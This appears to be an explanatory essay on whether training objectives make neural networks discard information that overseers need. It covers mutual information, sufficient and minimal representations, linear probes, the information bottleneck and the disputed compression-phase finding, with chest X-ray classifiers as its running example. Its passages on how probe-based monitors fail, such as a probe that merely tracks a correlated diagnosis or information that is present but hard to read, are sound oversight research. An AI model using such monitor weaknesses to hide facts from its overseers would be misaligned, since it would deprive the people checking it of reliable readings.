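# Do task-optimised representations throw away information that overseers need?

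## What it means for a representation to keep or lose information

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the whole list is that layer's representation of the input, usually written Z. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the right answer on many examples, computing a single number for the size of the error (the loss) and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The rule for computing the loss is the training objective.

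The training objective usually scores only a model's final output and puts no direct requirement on its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. An overseer, a person or system that inspects a model to judge or correct it, may want to read from the activations some fact that the objective never rewarded. Such a fact, written M, is an oversight property.

The network in *CheXNet* (2017) has 121 layers and was trained on 112,120 frontal chest X-rays labelled for up to 14 diseases. A hospital that runs such a classifier also needs to know something the disease labels don't cover, which is whether an image is an X-ray at all and, if so, whether it shows a chest. Images do sometimes get misfiled, and Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) point out in *A knee cannot have lung disease* that hospital staff label and link them partly by hand. Their retrained copy of the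 network assigned lung disease to X-rays of hands.

This failure is unsurprising given the training objective. The retrained copy outputs 15 probabilities, one for each disease and one for "no finding", and the loss compares each probability with its label. Every medical image in its training set was a chest X-ray. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) observes that knowing an image is an X-ray helps to catch foreign images but does not help to name the disease. The loss therefore did not directly reward the network for keeping that information. The network may have kept it anyway, but defining "kept" requires some information theory.

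### Entropy, mutual information and the one-way rule

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Z is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

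I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Suppose an image consists of two bits: A, which determines the diagnosis, and B, which determines whether the image is an X-ray. The bits are independent fair coin flips, so H(X) = 2. If the first layer copies both bits, then I(X;Z₁) = 2. If the second layer passes on only A, then I(X;Z₂) = 1 and I(B;Z₂) = 0. The third layer receives only A, so whatever it computes, B is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given its output.

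By the data processing inequality, if a network computes Z₂ from Z₁ alone, then I(M;Z₂) ≤ I(M;Z₁) for any fact M about the input, so later layers cannot regain information that earlier ones lost. The condition "from Z₁ alone" may not hold in the many modern networks with skip connections, which carry numbers past one or more layers. In these networks, single layers need not form a chain, though whole blocks of layers still do, as Achille and Soatto (2017) note in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. The chest X-ray classifier has skip connections, so a fact missing from one of its layers may have bypassed that layer.

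Mutual information also depends on the set of inputs over which it is measured. In a training set of chest X-rays, the answer to "is this an X-ray?" is always yes, so its entropy is zero and every network carries zero bits about it. For the operator's question, the measurement is only meaningful over the mix of images that might arrive in use. If half of those images are not X-rays, a perfect detector supplies 1 bit. If one in a hundred is not, it supplies only about 0.08 bits, even though that is all there is to know about the answer.

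A more awkward problem is that activations are (nearly) continuous numbers. When the input varies continuously and a layer computes its activations from it by a fixed continuous rule, I(X;Z) is infinite unless the activations never change (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019, *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*). Intuitively, a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode an entire image. Researchers avoid this by sorting activations into bins or adding noise, so the amount of information they report depends partly on the bins or the noise. Information about a yes-or-no property stays finite, since I(M;Z) can never exceed H(M), but it could still be hidden in distant decimal places, so "present somewhere in the numbers" can be a very weak claim.

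### Sufficient and minimal representations

Write Y for the training target, here the disease labels. A representation is sufficient for Y if it keeps everything the input has to offer about Y:

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

If Z is sufficient, going back to the original image would not improve the diagnosis once Z is known. A sufficient representation is minimal if I(X;Z) is as small as it can be while Z remains sufficient. Cvitkovic and Koliander note that any irreversible processing of a minimal sufficient representation loses some information about Y.

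In the two-bit example, with Y = A, the pair (A, B) is sufficient but not minimal, A alone is both, and B alone is neither. A classifier built on (A, B) and one built on A alone can make identical diagnoses and so reach the same loss, but an operator can find out whether the image is an X-ray only from the first. An objective that scores diagnoses permits either representation. Which one a trained network comes to resemble is mostly an empirical question.

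B is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, meaning that it affects the input but is statistically independent of the target, so I(Y;B) = 0. Many properties that overseers care about are not pure nuisances. If B instead agreed with A three times in four, the minimal representation A would still carry about 0.19 bits about B. An overseer could then use A to guess B, but not to detect it reliably.

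A representation is sufficient only relative to a task or list of tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) defines the coarsest description of the input that still determines the answer to every task on a list, and shows that adding a task can make that description finer but never coarser. Adding the operator's question to the diagnostic one means the representation must keep (A, B) rather than only A. If a representation gives two inputs the same activations but a task needs different answers for them, no reader of those activations can get both right.

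Performance on the original task is a poor guide to what information a network has kept. In nine matched pairs of image encoders, Meng and colleagues found an average gap of only 0.0036 in performance on the original task, but a gap of 0.17 in how well the representation could be reused to learn new tasks from a few examples. The more reusable encoder in each pair was trained with an extra term in its objective that rewarded keeping certain distinctions, so the result shows that training can preserve such information, but not whether ordinary training does.

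### Information that a given reader can use

Mutual information does not account for how much computation it takes to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal those plans, but they are useless to an analyst without the key.

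Their remedy is to name the readers in advance. Let V be a class of readers, for example all linear ones, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights and turn the total into a probability. Each reader looks at Z and gives a probability for every possible value of M. Its error on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value: zero for a confident correct answer, 1 bit for an even guess between two options. Write H_V(M|Z) for the lowest average error that readers in V can reach with Z in hand, and H_V(M|∅) for the lowest they can reach without it. Usable information is the drop:

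I_V(Z→M) = H_V(M|∅) − H_V(M|Z)

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is narrower, it can be far less.

Even a two-bit representation can contain all the information about something and leave none of it usable. Let B be the bit the overseer wants and K an independent fair coin flip. Suppose the network's representation Z consists of K and a scrambled bit S, which is 0 when B and K agree and 1 when they differ. Neither K nor S alone gives any information about B, but together they determine it, so I(B;Z) = 1. Now let V be the set of linear readers. Across the four equally likely cases, any weighting that improves the prediction in some cases worsens it at least as much in others, so a linear reader can do no better than answer "50 per cent" every time. Its error is 1 bit, the same as without Z, so the usable information is zero.

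(This holds for the logarithmic error in the definition. If one merely counts right answers, a straight line can put three of the four cases on the correct side and score 75 per cent, so it matters which measure a study reports.)

If the linear reader is also given the product of K and S, the whole bit becomes usable, even though the product adds no new information. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise states that features cannot create information but can make existing information easier to use. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, even though mutual information cannot.

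Trained networks behave this way for the task they learned. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear probes to a 50-layer image classifier at sixteen successive points. The probes' error in naming the object in the picture fell from 94 per cent at the first point to 31 per cent at the last. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio first averaged each channel of activations over the whole image. This discards spatial detail and may raise the error at early layers, so the exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, but its direction fits the theory. Nothing guarantees the same improvement for a property that the objective does not reward, and the later layers may well be the worse place to look for it.

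### Probes

The readers that Alain and Bengio fitted are probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Each of their probes is a single linear layer. The experimenter records the activations for a set of inputs with known labels, then adjusts only the probe's weights to minimise its prediction error. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The labels need not be the ones the network trained on. An X-ray operator could run X-rays and other images through the classifier and train a probe to separate them, though the other images would have to come from outside the classifier's training set.

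H(M) minus a probe's average log loss on fresh examples estimates how much information about M that kind of probe can use. Apart from sampling error, this estimate cannot exceed I(M;Z). Success on fresh examples is therefore good evidence that the information is there, at least for inputs like the test examples. Researchers disagree about how much more success proves, but failure is much harder to interpret.

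### Erased, hard to read, unused

An overseer can miss a property in more than one way. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and separates three things that people tend to conflate under that word: whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A state can carry information in a format the system can't use, and the system may not use information even when the format is usable.

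A property is erased from a representation when I(M;Z) = 0, as B is once only A remains. No probe can then recover it from that layer, however elaborate the probe or however much labelled data is available. The overseer has to go back to an earlier layer or to the input. *Chester*, a chest X-ray tool that Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019) built to run in a web browser, uses the input. A separate network tries to reconstruct each incoming image, and the tool gives no diagnosis if the reconstruction is too poor, so the check does not rely on what the disease classifier has kept.

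A property is hard to read when I(M;Z) is above zero but the overseer's chosen readers can use little or none of that information. The scrambled bit is the extreme case. Baker and colleagues give a natural example: the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple reader could pick it out only after much more processing. Meng and colleagues deliberately made information hard to read by applying reversible changes of coordinates to a network's activations. With one convention for all inputs, new tasks reused the representation with a score of 0.41. When the convention varied from input to input, the score fell to 0.015, and undoing the changes brought it back to 0.41. An overseer whose probe finds nothing may therefore wrongly conclude that the property is absent. The network's later layers may be far more capable readers than the probe, so the model could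 still act on that property.

A property is unused when a reader can recover it but changing it, with everything else held fixed, would not change the model's output. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a very simple example in which a representation has two independent parts and a classifier uses only one of them. The other part is perfectly readable but has no effect on the output. Chest X-ray classifiers seem to come close to this, since Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *FRODO*, and later Wollek and colleagues, could still identify images of the wrong body part from the classifiers' internal activations.

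A property that the model represents but doesn't use can still help an overseer who only wants the fact, because a probe can recover it where tests of the model's answers would miss it. But the probe's reading doesn't explain what the model did. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers in earlier probing studies were tempted to treat such readings as explanations. The usual way to check whether a model uses the information is to alter it inside the network and see whether the output changes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports such a check on four language models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, linear probes could often recover which broader category a concept belongs to, but pushing the activations along the directions they had found only weakly changed the words the model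 predicted. The model might still use the same information in some other form.

These labels apply to a property at a particular layer, for a particular class of readers and population of inputs. The same fact can be easy to read at layer 20 and gone by layer 100. A single failed probe does not establish which label applies. According to Su and Zhang, the information may be missing from the activations, the probe may not be powerful enough to extract it, or the experiment may have too few examples to reveal it. When they tried to read from video representations how fast a drone was approaching or receding, their best correlation on held-out data was 0.08. They then calculated that their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the representations could have held a moderately strong signal that the probe would probably have missed.

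## Theory: what a training objective requires a network to keep

In their survey *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) warned that it is often hard to know in advance which variations in the data will matter. They distinguished between building features that ignore whatever the current task doesn't need, which throws information away, and separating the different sources of variation while keeping them. Since a set of features may be used for several tasks, they recommended discarding as little information as is practical.

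If a representation has to discard some information, they suggested first discarding the kinds of variation that are rarest in the training data. That makes sense for most later tasks but is awkward for an overseer, who is often looking for the rare case.

This is advice to designers. What a given loss requires a network to keep is a separate question, which decision theory can answer fairly exactly.

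### Which inputs a loss lets a network merge

Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, uses an example of two chest X-rays to show that the information a network needs depends on how the loss scores its answers. Given everything visible in each X-ray, the probability of pneumonia is 0.55 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best answer to both images is "pneumonia", so a network can give them identical activations without increasing its loss. Under log loss, the logarithmic error used earlier to define usable information, the best outputs are pneumonia probabilities of 0.55 for one image and 0.95 for the other. If the two images are equally common and the network merges them, its best output for both is 0.75, which increases the loss by an average of 0.17 bits per image. An overseer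 who wants to send doubtful cases to a radiologist can therefore rely on the distinction between the images surviving in a network that is optimal for log loss, but not in one that is optimal for zero-one loss.

Each input x has an optimal output a*(x), the one with the lowest expected loss given x. The Bayes quotient groups inputs into cells, where two inputs share a cell if they have the same optimal output. If that output is always unique, a representation Z allows optimal performance exactly when some function c recovers it from Z, so that c(Z) = a*(X). Such a representation never merges inputs from different cells, but it may split a cell arbitrarily finely. A representation that meets this condition and splits no cells is minimal.

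| Loss | Optimal output for an input | What the network may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | The most probable class | How probable that class is |
| Squared error | The mean of the target | The spread: a certain 5 looks like an even chance of 0 or 10 |
| Absolute error | The median of the target | Anything that leaves the median unchanged |
| Brier (squared error on a probability, two classes) | The probability of class 1 | Anything that leaves this probability unchanged |
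| Log loss, several classes | The probability of every class | Anything that leaves all these probabilities unchanged |
| Any strictly proper scoring rule (one that only the true distribution minimises) | The full distribution of the target | Anything that leaves the distribution unchanged |

(Losses based on comparing two answers, common in training reward models, which score other models' answers, have a quotient of their own.)

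Most classifiers train on log loss, because zero-one loss gives no useful gradient. The mutual-information definition of sufficiency, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), also corresponds to log loss. Log loss requires a language model to separate any two passages that imply different odds for the next word. But it lets a classifier put two X-rays with the same disease probabilities in one cell, however much they differ in the make of the scanner or the hospital they came from.

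Suppose a task is symmetric under rotation, so that rotating a scan never changes the right answer. Stewart (2026), in *Geometric Factorization of Sufficient Harmonic Representations*, proves that in this case a representation that merges all rotated copies of an input keeps everything the task needs, and that under a further condition no coarser representation does. An operator can't tell from that representation whether a scan arrived upside down.

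The requirement is weaker when an input has more than one optimal output. If either of two outputs is optimal for one input and only the first is optimal for another, a network may merge the inputs and give the first output to both. More importantly, the quotient covers only inputs that occur in the training distribution. An X-ray of a hand has probability zero among chest X-rays, so the loss places no requirement on the network's activations for it. The theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse* concerns this gap.

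### Why a low loss does not delete the rest

The quotient sets the minimum that a network must keep. The loss alone does not reward a well-trained network for dropping information above that minimum. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows this with a very simple construction.

Split the network into an encoder h, which computes the representation, and a head c, which computes the output from it. Now choose any fact q(x) about the input, append it to the representation, and let the head ignore it:

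h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c′(u, v) = c(u)

Every output is the same as before, so the loss is too. But the new representation contains q(x), which the old one may not have. So nobody can tell from a network's predictions alone, however good they are, whether it has deleted a fact that the task doesn't need. Sevetlidis likewise concludes that a claim that a network has learned compressed or invariant representations needs support from something besides its predictions, such as the architecture, an extra term in the objective or a direct measurement.

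So a sufficient representation can discard extra information, but it has to do so only if something also pushes it to be minimal. That pressure can come from a narrow layer that has no room for extra facts, or from noise. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and found that networks can compute the same function with very different representations, but that a network that must tolerate noise in its weights has less freedom and has to use a representation specific to its task. Intuitively, a head can ignore an extra fact by giving it a weight of zero, but if noise changes that weight, the fact affects the output and adds error.

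Sevetlidis's experiments on Bayes-sufficient representations show that an encoder's width affects how much information it keeps. In an artificial dataset, each example has a side, positive or negative, and a level from 1 to 5. On the positive side, the chance that the label is 1 rises with the level from 0.55 to 0.95, and on the negative side it falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The side alone determines the best guess of the label, while the exact probability depends on both side and level. Sevetlidis trained small encoders on noisy measurements of these variables, then fitted probes to predict the level, for which chance accuracy is 20 per cent. The probe scored 20.0 per cent on a narrow encoder trained only to guess the label and 31.3 per cent on a wide one. It scored 47.6 per cent on a wide encoder trained on the probabilities.

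A wide encoder with random weights scored 34.7 per cent, slightly more than the wide one trained on classes. So classification training seems to have made the level a little harder to read even without a narrow layer, though it may not have erased anything.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of wildlife. Sevetlidis took a network already trained on general images and trained it further to name the biological family of an organism, using 277 species from 40 families. Before this further training, a linear probe named the species correctly 46.2 per cent of the time. Afterwards it scored 42.9 per cent if the representation had 512 numbers and 31.5 per cent if it had 64. A 64-number representation can hold more species information than this, since one trained on species scored 51.5 per cent. The coarse objective and the narrow layer together removed much of the detail that the probe could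 read, though 31.5 per cent is still far above the chance rate of less than half a per cent.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the pressure towards minimality into an explicit objective. They looked for a code Z that is as short as possible while keeping information about a chosen variable Y, and so minimised

I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y)

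The first term penalises each bit the code keeps about the input, the second rewards each bit it keeps about Y, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β is zero, the best code maps every input to the same point. As β grows without limit, the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. The trade-off is needed because most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, according to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning.

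What the code keeps depends on the choice of Y. Tishby and colleagues give the example of speech, where Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so a code built to predict it can be very short, and the objective doesn't reward keeping anything about the voice that doesn't help predict the words.

The best code has a revealing form. The probability that it sends input x to codeword z is proportional to

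p(z) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss from forecasting Y with the codeword's probabilities rather than the input's own. The input appears only through its forecast p(y|x). Two inputs with the same forecast therefore get the same treatment, which is the log-loss quotient again. What the bottleneck adds is that it can also merge inputs whose forecasts differ, if the difference is worth too little. Take the X-rays at 0.55 and 0.95 as the only two inputs, equally likely. Separating them costs 1 bit about the input and gains 0.17 bits about the disease. A code that must either merge them or separate them completely will merge them whenever β is below about 5.8.

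Achille and Soatto write the trade-off as H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X), where β now multiplies the other term. Minimising this expression gives a minimal sufficient representation as β approaches zero. The first term is the ordinary log loss, and the second penalises information about the input. Standard training omits this penalty, and researchers disagree about whether such training compresses representations anyway.

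Engineers have good reasons to want compression. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) points out that a vehicle doesn't need a model of how every surface reflects light to decide whether to steer right. But an investigator asking why the vehicle swerved on a wet road might well want that model.

### A limit on what a representation can carry about nuisances

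If a representation is sufficient, how much room does it have left for facts unrelated to the task? Achille and Soatto prove a limit. For any nuisance N,

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

The proof takes four steps.

1. The representation depends on Y and N only through the input, so by the data processing inequality it can't carry more about the two together than about the input: I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the left side: I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
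3. A nuisance is independent of the target, so knowing N leaves the uncertainty about Y unchanged, and having N alongside Z can only reduce it. Hence I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y).
4. Because Z is sufficient, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Substituting this into the earlier steps gives the result.

The representation Z holds I(Z;X) bits about the input X, and the task uses I(X;Y) of them, so at most the remaining bits can be about nuisances. In the two-bit example, where A is the target and B is an independent bit, the representation (A, B) holds 2 bits and the task uses 1, leaving 1 for B. The representation A holds only the 1 bit the task uses, so it can't carry information about B or any other nuisance.

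A positive remainder may be information about a nuisance other than the one the overseer cares about. If the input has a third independent bit C, the representation (A, C) also has 1 spare bit but carries no information about B. Achille and Soatto show that the spare bits are always about some nuisance, up to an error of at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the input.

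The limit assumes that the representation is sufficient, which a real network only approximates. It also assumes that the representation's information about N all comes from the input, and not, say, from a file name supplied separately. I(Z;X) must also be finite, or the limit rules nothing out, and in a network with continuous activations and no noise it is usually infinite.

A minimal sufficient representation may also have to keep information that is independent of the label. In Sevetlidis's artificial dataset, the chances of a 1 on the positive and negative sides average to one half at every level, so the level alone gives no information about the label and is by definition a nuisance. But the exact probability of a 1 on each side depends on the level, so a minimal sufficient representation for log loss has to keep all 2.32 bits of it. This is still within the limit on nuisance information,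 because the representation has 3.32 bits about the side and level and the task accounts for only 0.27, which leaves 3.05. A minimal sufficient representation is certain to be free of nuisances only when the input fully determines the label. Otherwise it carries as little information about them as a sufficient representation can, which may be quite a lot.

### When the property is correlated with the target

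*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of fruit. A representation that encodes only shape still contains a good deal of information about colour, because something shaped like a banana is probably yellow.

The two-bit example shows what such a correlation does to a monitor. Let A be a disease, present in half the images, and let B be whether the image came from a portable scanner. Suppose they agree 90 per cent of the time, and the network keeps only A. Then

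I(B;Z) = 1 − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

where H(0.9) is the entropy of a coin that lands one way nine times in ten. A probe trained to detect portable scanners from this representation will score 90 per cent, and an overseer could easily take that as evidence that the network has kept the fact. But the probe is really a disease detector. It gets every image right in which disease and scanner agree, and every other image wrong.

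It helps to write B as A combined with a third bit E, which is 1 in the exceptional cases where the two disagree. If E is independent of A, it is a true nuisance, and the minimal representation carries nothing about it. The 0.53 bits are what anyone could infer about the scanner from the diagnosis, and the missing 0.47 bits are the exceptions. (Applying Achille and Soatto's limit directly to B would give the wrong answer of zero bits, because B isn't independent of the target.)

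If the network moves to a hospital where the choice of scanner is unrelated to the disease, the monitor's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If the monitor reports probabilities, it does worse than guessing, because it still gives 90 per cent to an answer that is right half the time. Its average log loss is 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for ignoring the network and always reporting 50 per cent. A monitor that read B directly from the representation (A, B) would have been unaffected.

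Almudévar and Ortega call a representation minimal for a target if it carries no further information about the input once the target is known. An overseer can therefore test a probe separately on images with the disease and images without it. If the probe does no better than a constant guess within each group, it was only detecting the diagnosis.

### Changing the loss and adding objectives

An overseer often takes a network that somebody else trained, freezes it, and uses its activations to answer a new question. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, studies a simple case of this, where the inputs and labels stay the same and only the loss changes. One loss is finer than another if it requires every distinction that the other does and at least one more. A representation that is optimal for the finer loss also works for the coarser one. But a representation that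 is minimal for the coarser loss can't be optimal for the finer one, however powerful a reader is fitted to it.

When the new loss is log loss, the cost is exact. The best achievable loss is H(Y|Z) from the representation and H(Y|X) from the full input, and the difference between them is

H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|Z)

the information about Y that the input has and the representation lacks. The same algebra holds if the overseer's property M takes the place of Y. A monitor for M falls short by at least I(M;X|Z) bits, which comes to 0.47 in the scanner example.

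In the artificial dataset, Sevetlidis compared the full input with a representation that kept only the side. Both allowed 75 per cent accuracy, but log loss was 0.0584 nats higher with the second (a nat is about 1.44 bits), close to the predicted 0.0585. The representation was built by hand, so this result confirms the arithmetic more than it shows anything about networks.

Sevetlidis trained an encoder to classify similar data through a single noisy number, which is about as tight a bottleneck as possible, and then froze it. A new head trained on the encoder's output for log loss did 0.017 nats worse than one that saw the full input. If the encoder had kept only the class, the gap would have been 0.063 nats, so it retained a good part of the detail that its objective didn't need. The gap nearly disappeared when training on log loss could also change the encoder.

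Results on real photographs are harder to interpret. CIFAR-10H records how people split their votes when labelling each of 10,000 small images. A frozen encoder trained only on the majority label predicted these splits worse than one trained on the votes themselves (a divergence of 0.79 nats against 0.62). Sevetlidis's explanation, lost detail about human uncertainty, can account for only part of the 0.17-nat gap, because knowing only the majority label adds just 0.095 nats of divergence on these images. The encoder trained on votes also predicted the majority label more accurately (77 against 70 per cent), so better classification may explain some of the gap.

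Adding objectives helps the overseer. A network that is optimal for two objectives must separate a pair of inputs if either objective needs different outputs for them. Its cells are therefore the overlaps between the two objectives' cells, so extra tasks never make the required description coarser, as Meng and colleagues showed. An objective adds nothing if its answer follows from the answers to the existing ones. For example, a network that must already give the species doesn't have to keep anything more to give the family.

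The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the loss rises when the network discards the information. If the scanner agrees with the disease 90 per cent of the time, answering the new question from the diagnosis alone, and so ignoring the exceptions, adds 0.47 bits per image to the loss. If they agree 99 per cent of the time, it adds only 0.08 bits, and a network with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by using the space for other information. Ignoring exceptions that never occur in training adds nothing to the training loss.

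### Later tasks in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains without human labels. It takes two altered versions, or views, of the same image, such as two random crops with distorted colours, and rewards the network for giving them matching representations. Each view is, in effect, the other's label. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examines how this training affects later tasks.

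Call the views V₁ and V₂. A minimal sufficient representation of V₁ keeps what it shares with V₂ and drops the rest. For any later question M, Wang and colleagues prove that

I(V₁;M) = I(Z;M) + I(V₁;M|V₂)

The last term is the information lost, which is everything the first view reveals about M that the second doesn't. The paper's example pairs the video and sound of the same scene. The two share enough information to identify a person, but the sound helps little in tracking an object across the frame, so a minimal representation of the video would be poor for tracking.

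To test this, they added a term to the objective that rewarded the network for being able to reconstruct its input. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the extra term hardly changed a linear classifier's accuracy on the same dataset (85.76 to 85.78 per cent), but raised accuracy on a dataset of flowers from 42.8 to 54.2 per cent. For a network trained on STL-10, another image set, it raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3 to 94.7 per cent. These gains are at least consistent with the theory, because types of flower and types of traffic sign differ in colour, which the random distortions make unreliable across views. Longer training without the extra term lowered average accuracy on the other datasets.

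The effect was weaker with ordinary labelled training, where the reconstruction term raised accuracy on flowers from 46.1 to 49.1 per cent but lowered it on textures from 34.1 to 32.8 per cent.

These scores come from linear classifiers, so the extra term might have made existing information easier to read rather than preserved more of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the information is already in the most suitable form. They also tried penalising whatever the two views didn't share, and because accuracy barely changed, they concluded that the original representation was already close to minimal. That inference is weaker, because they chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the original dataset, which could favour a penalty too weak to delete much.

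## Measuring compression during training: a disputed finding

Dropping facts that a network's task doesn't need usually neither raises nor lowers its training loss. In 2017 two researchers reported that networks drop such facts anyway. If ordinary training generally had this effect, an overseer would have to expect networks to lose facts outside the task as training went on, and might do better to inspect copies saved early. Other researchers soon challenged the finding, and much of the argument was about how to measure mutual information in a network.

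### Fitting, then compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained very small networks on an artificial task. Each input was a string of 12 bits representing 12 points on a sphere. All 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely, so each carried 12 bits of information. The label was binary, and its probability stayed the same when the pattern of points was rotated. Rotation sorts the patterns into 64 groups, so a minimal sufficient representation needs at most 6 of the 12 bits, and a network could discard the rest without losing information about the label.

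The layers narrowed from 12 numbers to 2. Each layer applied the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. The loss included no penalty on information.

To estimate mutual information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced every activation with the number of its bin. They then counted how often each combination of bin numbers occurred across the 4,096 inputs. They did this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights. They plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label, on a chart called the information plane.

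For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, their measured information about the input slowly fell, in what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase. The trained layers ended close to the best trade-off that the information bottleneck allows, and the researchers concluded that deep learning finds approximately minimal sufficient representations. In networks trained on only 5 per cent of the inputs, however, compression also removed information about the label.

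Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training method. Early on, different batches of examples push the weights in much the same direction. Once the error is small, they mostly push in different directions, and the weights move randomly among settings that keep the error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement makes the network lose details of the input that it doesn't need to predict the label. They also suggested that this loss explains why deep networks generalise, or do well on examples they haven't seen.

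They measured information only on artificial tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, they checked only that the weight updates changed from steady to noisy, as on the artificial tasks.

### How bins can create the fall

The trouble with this measurement is that the true quantity can't have changed. The networks added no noise, so the input fixes the activations completely. Hence H(Z|X) = 0 and

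I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z)

If all 4,096 inputs produce different activations, then H(Z) = log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Tanh never gives the same value for two different numbers. A layer could still merge two inputs if their weighted sums happened to be exactly equal, but for almost every choice of weights this doesn't happen, even when the layer is narrower than the one before. So I(X;Z) is 12 bits before training, 12 bits after it and 12 bits at every point between. (With continuous inputs it would be infinite throughout.)

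Training can change how many inputs share a bin. Suppose two equally likely inputs reach a tanh unit as 1 and 2, and the unit outputs 0.76 and 0.96. Each bin is about 0.067 (2/30) wide, so these values land in different bins and the measured information is 1 bit. Now suppose training triples the weights. The inputs reach the unit as 3 and 6, and it outputs 0.995 and 0.99999. Both values are in the top bin, which starts at 0.933, so the measured information is zero. But the activations still differ, and any reader that can distinguish 0.995 from 0.99999 can recover the whole bit.

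In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 2017 network with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves rose towards the constant 12 bits.

### The case against a general compression phase

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, first presented in 2018) tested the account with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the two phases in tanh networks. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which was by then more common in practice and which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For ReLU they used 100 equal bins covering all the activations that occurred during training. Measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the last layer, which used an S-shaped function, showed compression.

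In the worked example, a ReLU unit leaves inputs of 1 and 2 unchanged, but turns them into 3 and 6 after its weights triple. Larger weights push the two values further apart, so they are more likely to fall into different bins when the bin width is fixed.

Saxe and colleagues also calculated the effect for a single unit with normally distributed input. As the weight grows, the binned information in a tanh unit first rises and then falls towards 1 bit. This happens without any learning, because nearly every input ends up in the top or bottom bin. When they used narrower bins near −1 and 1, where tanh flattens out, compression disappeared from most layers of the full network. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers and fell only in the smallest and last layers, near the end of training.

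Adding noise to the calculation instead of binning has the same difficulty, because someone still has to choose how much noise to add. Saxe and colleagues point out that two networks can compute the same function but get different scores. For example, if a hidden unit passes on an input with variance 1, and the calculation assumes noise of variance 1, the measured information is 0.5 bits. Dividing the weight going into the unit by 10 and multiplying the weight coming out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged but reduces the measured information to 0.007 bits. Binned and noisy estimates can also violate the data processing inequality by showing more information in a later layer than in an earlier one, because the bins and the noise aren't part of the network.

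Other results contradicted the rest of the 2017 account. Networks without any measured compression could generalise well, and tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed while overfitting (fitting the training examples better than new ones). Training on the whole dataset at each step produced about as much compression as training on random batches, so random wandering of the weights can't be the main cause.

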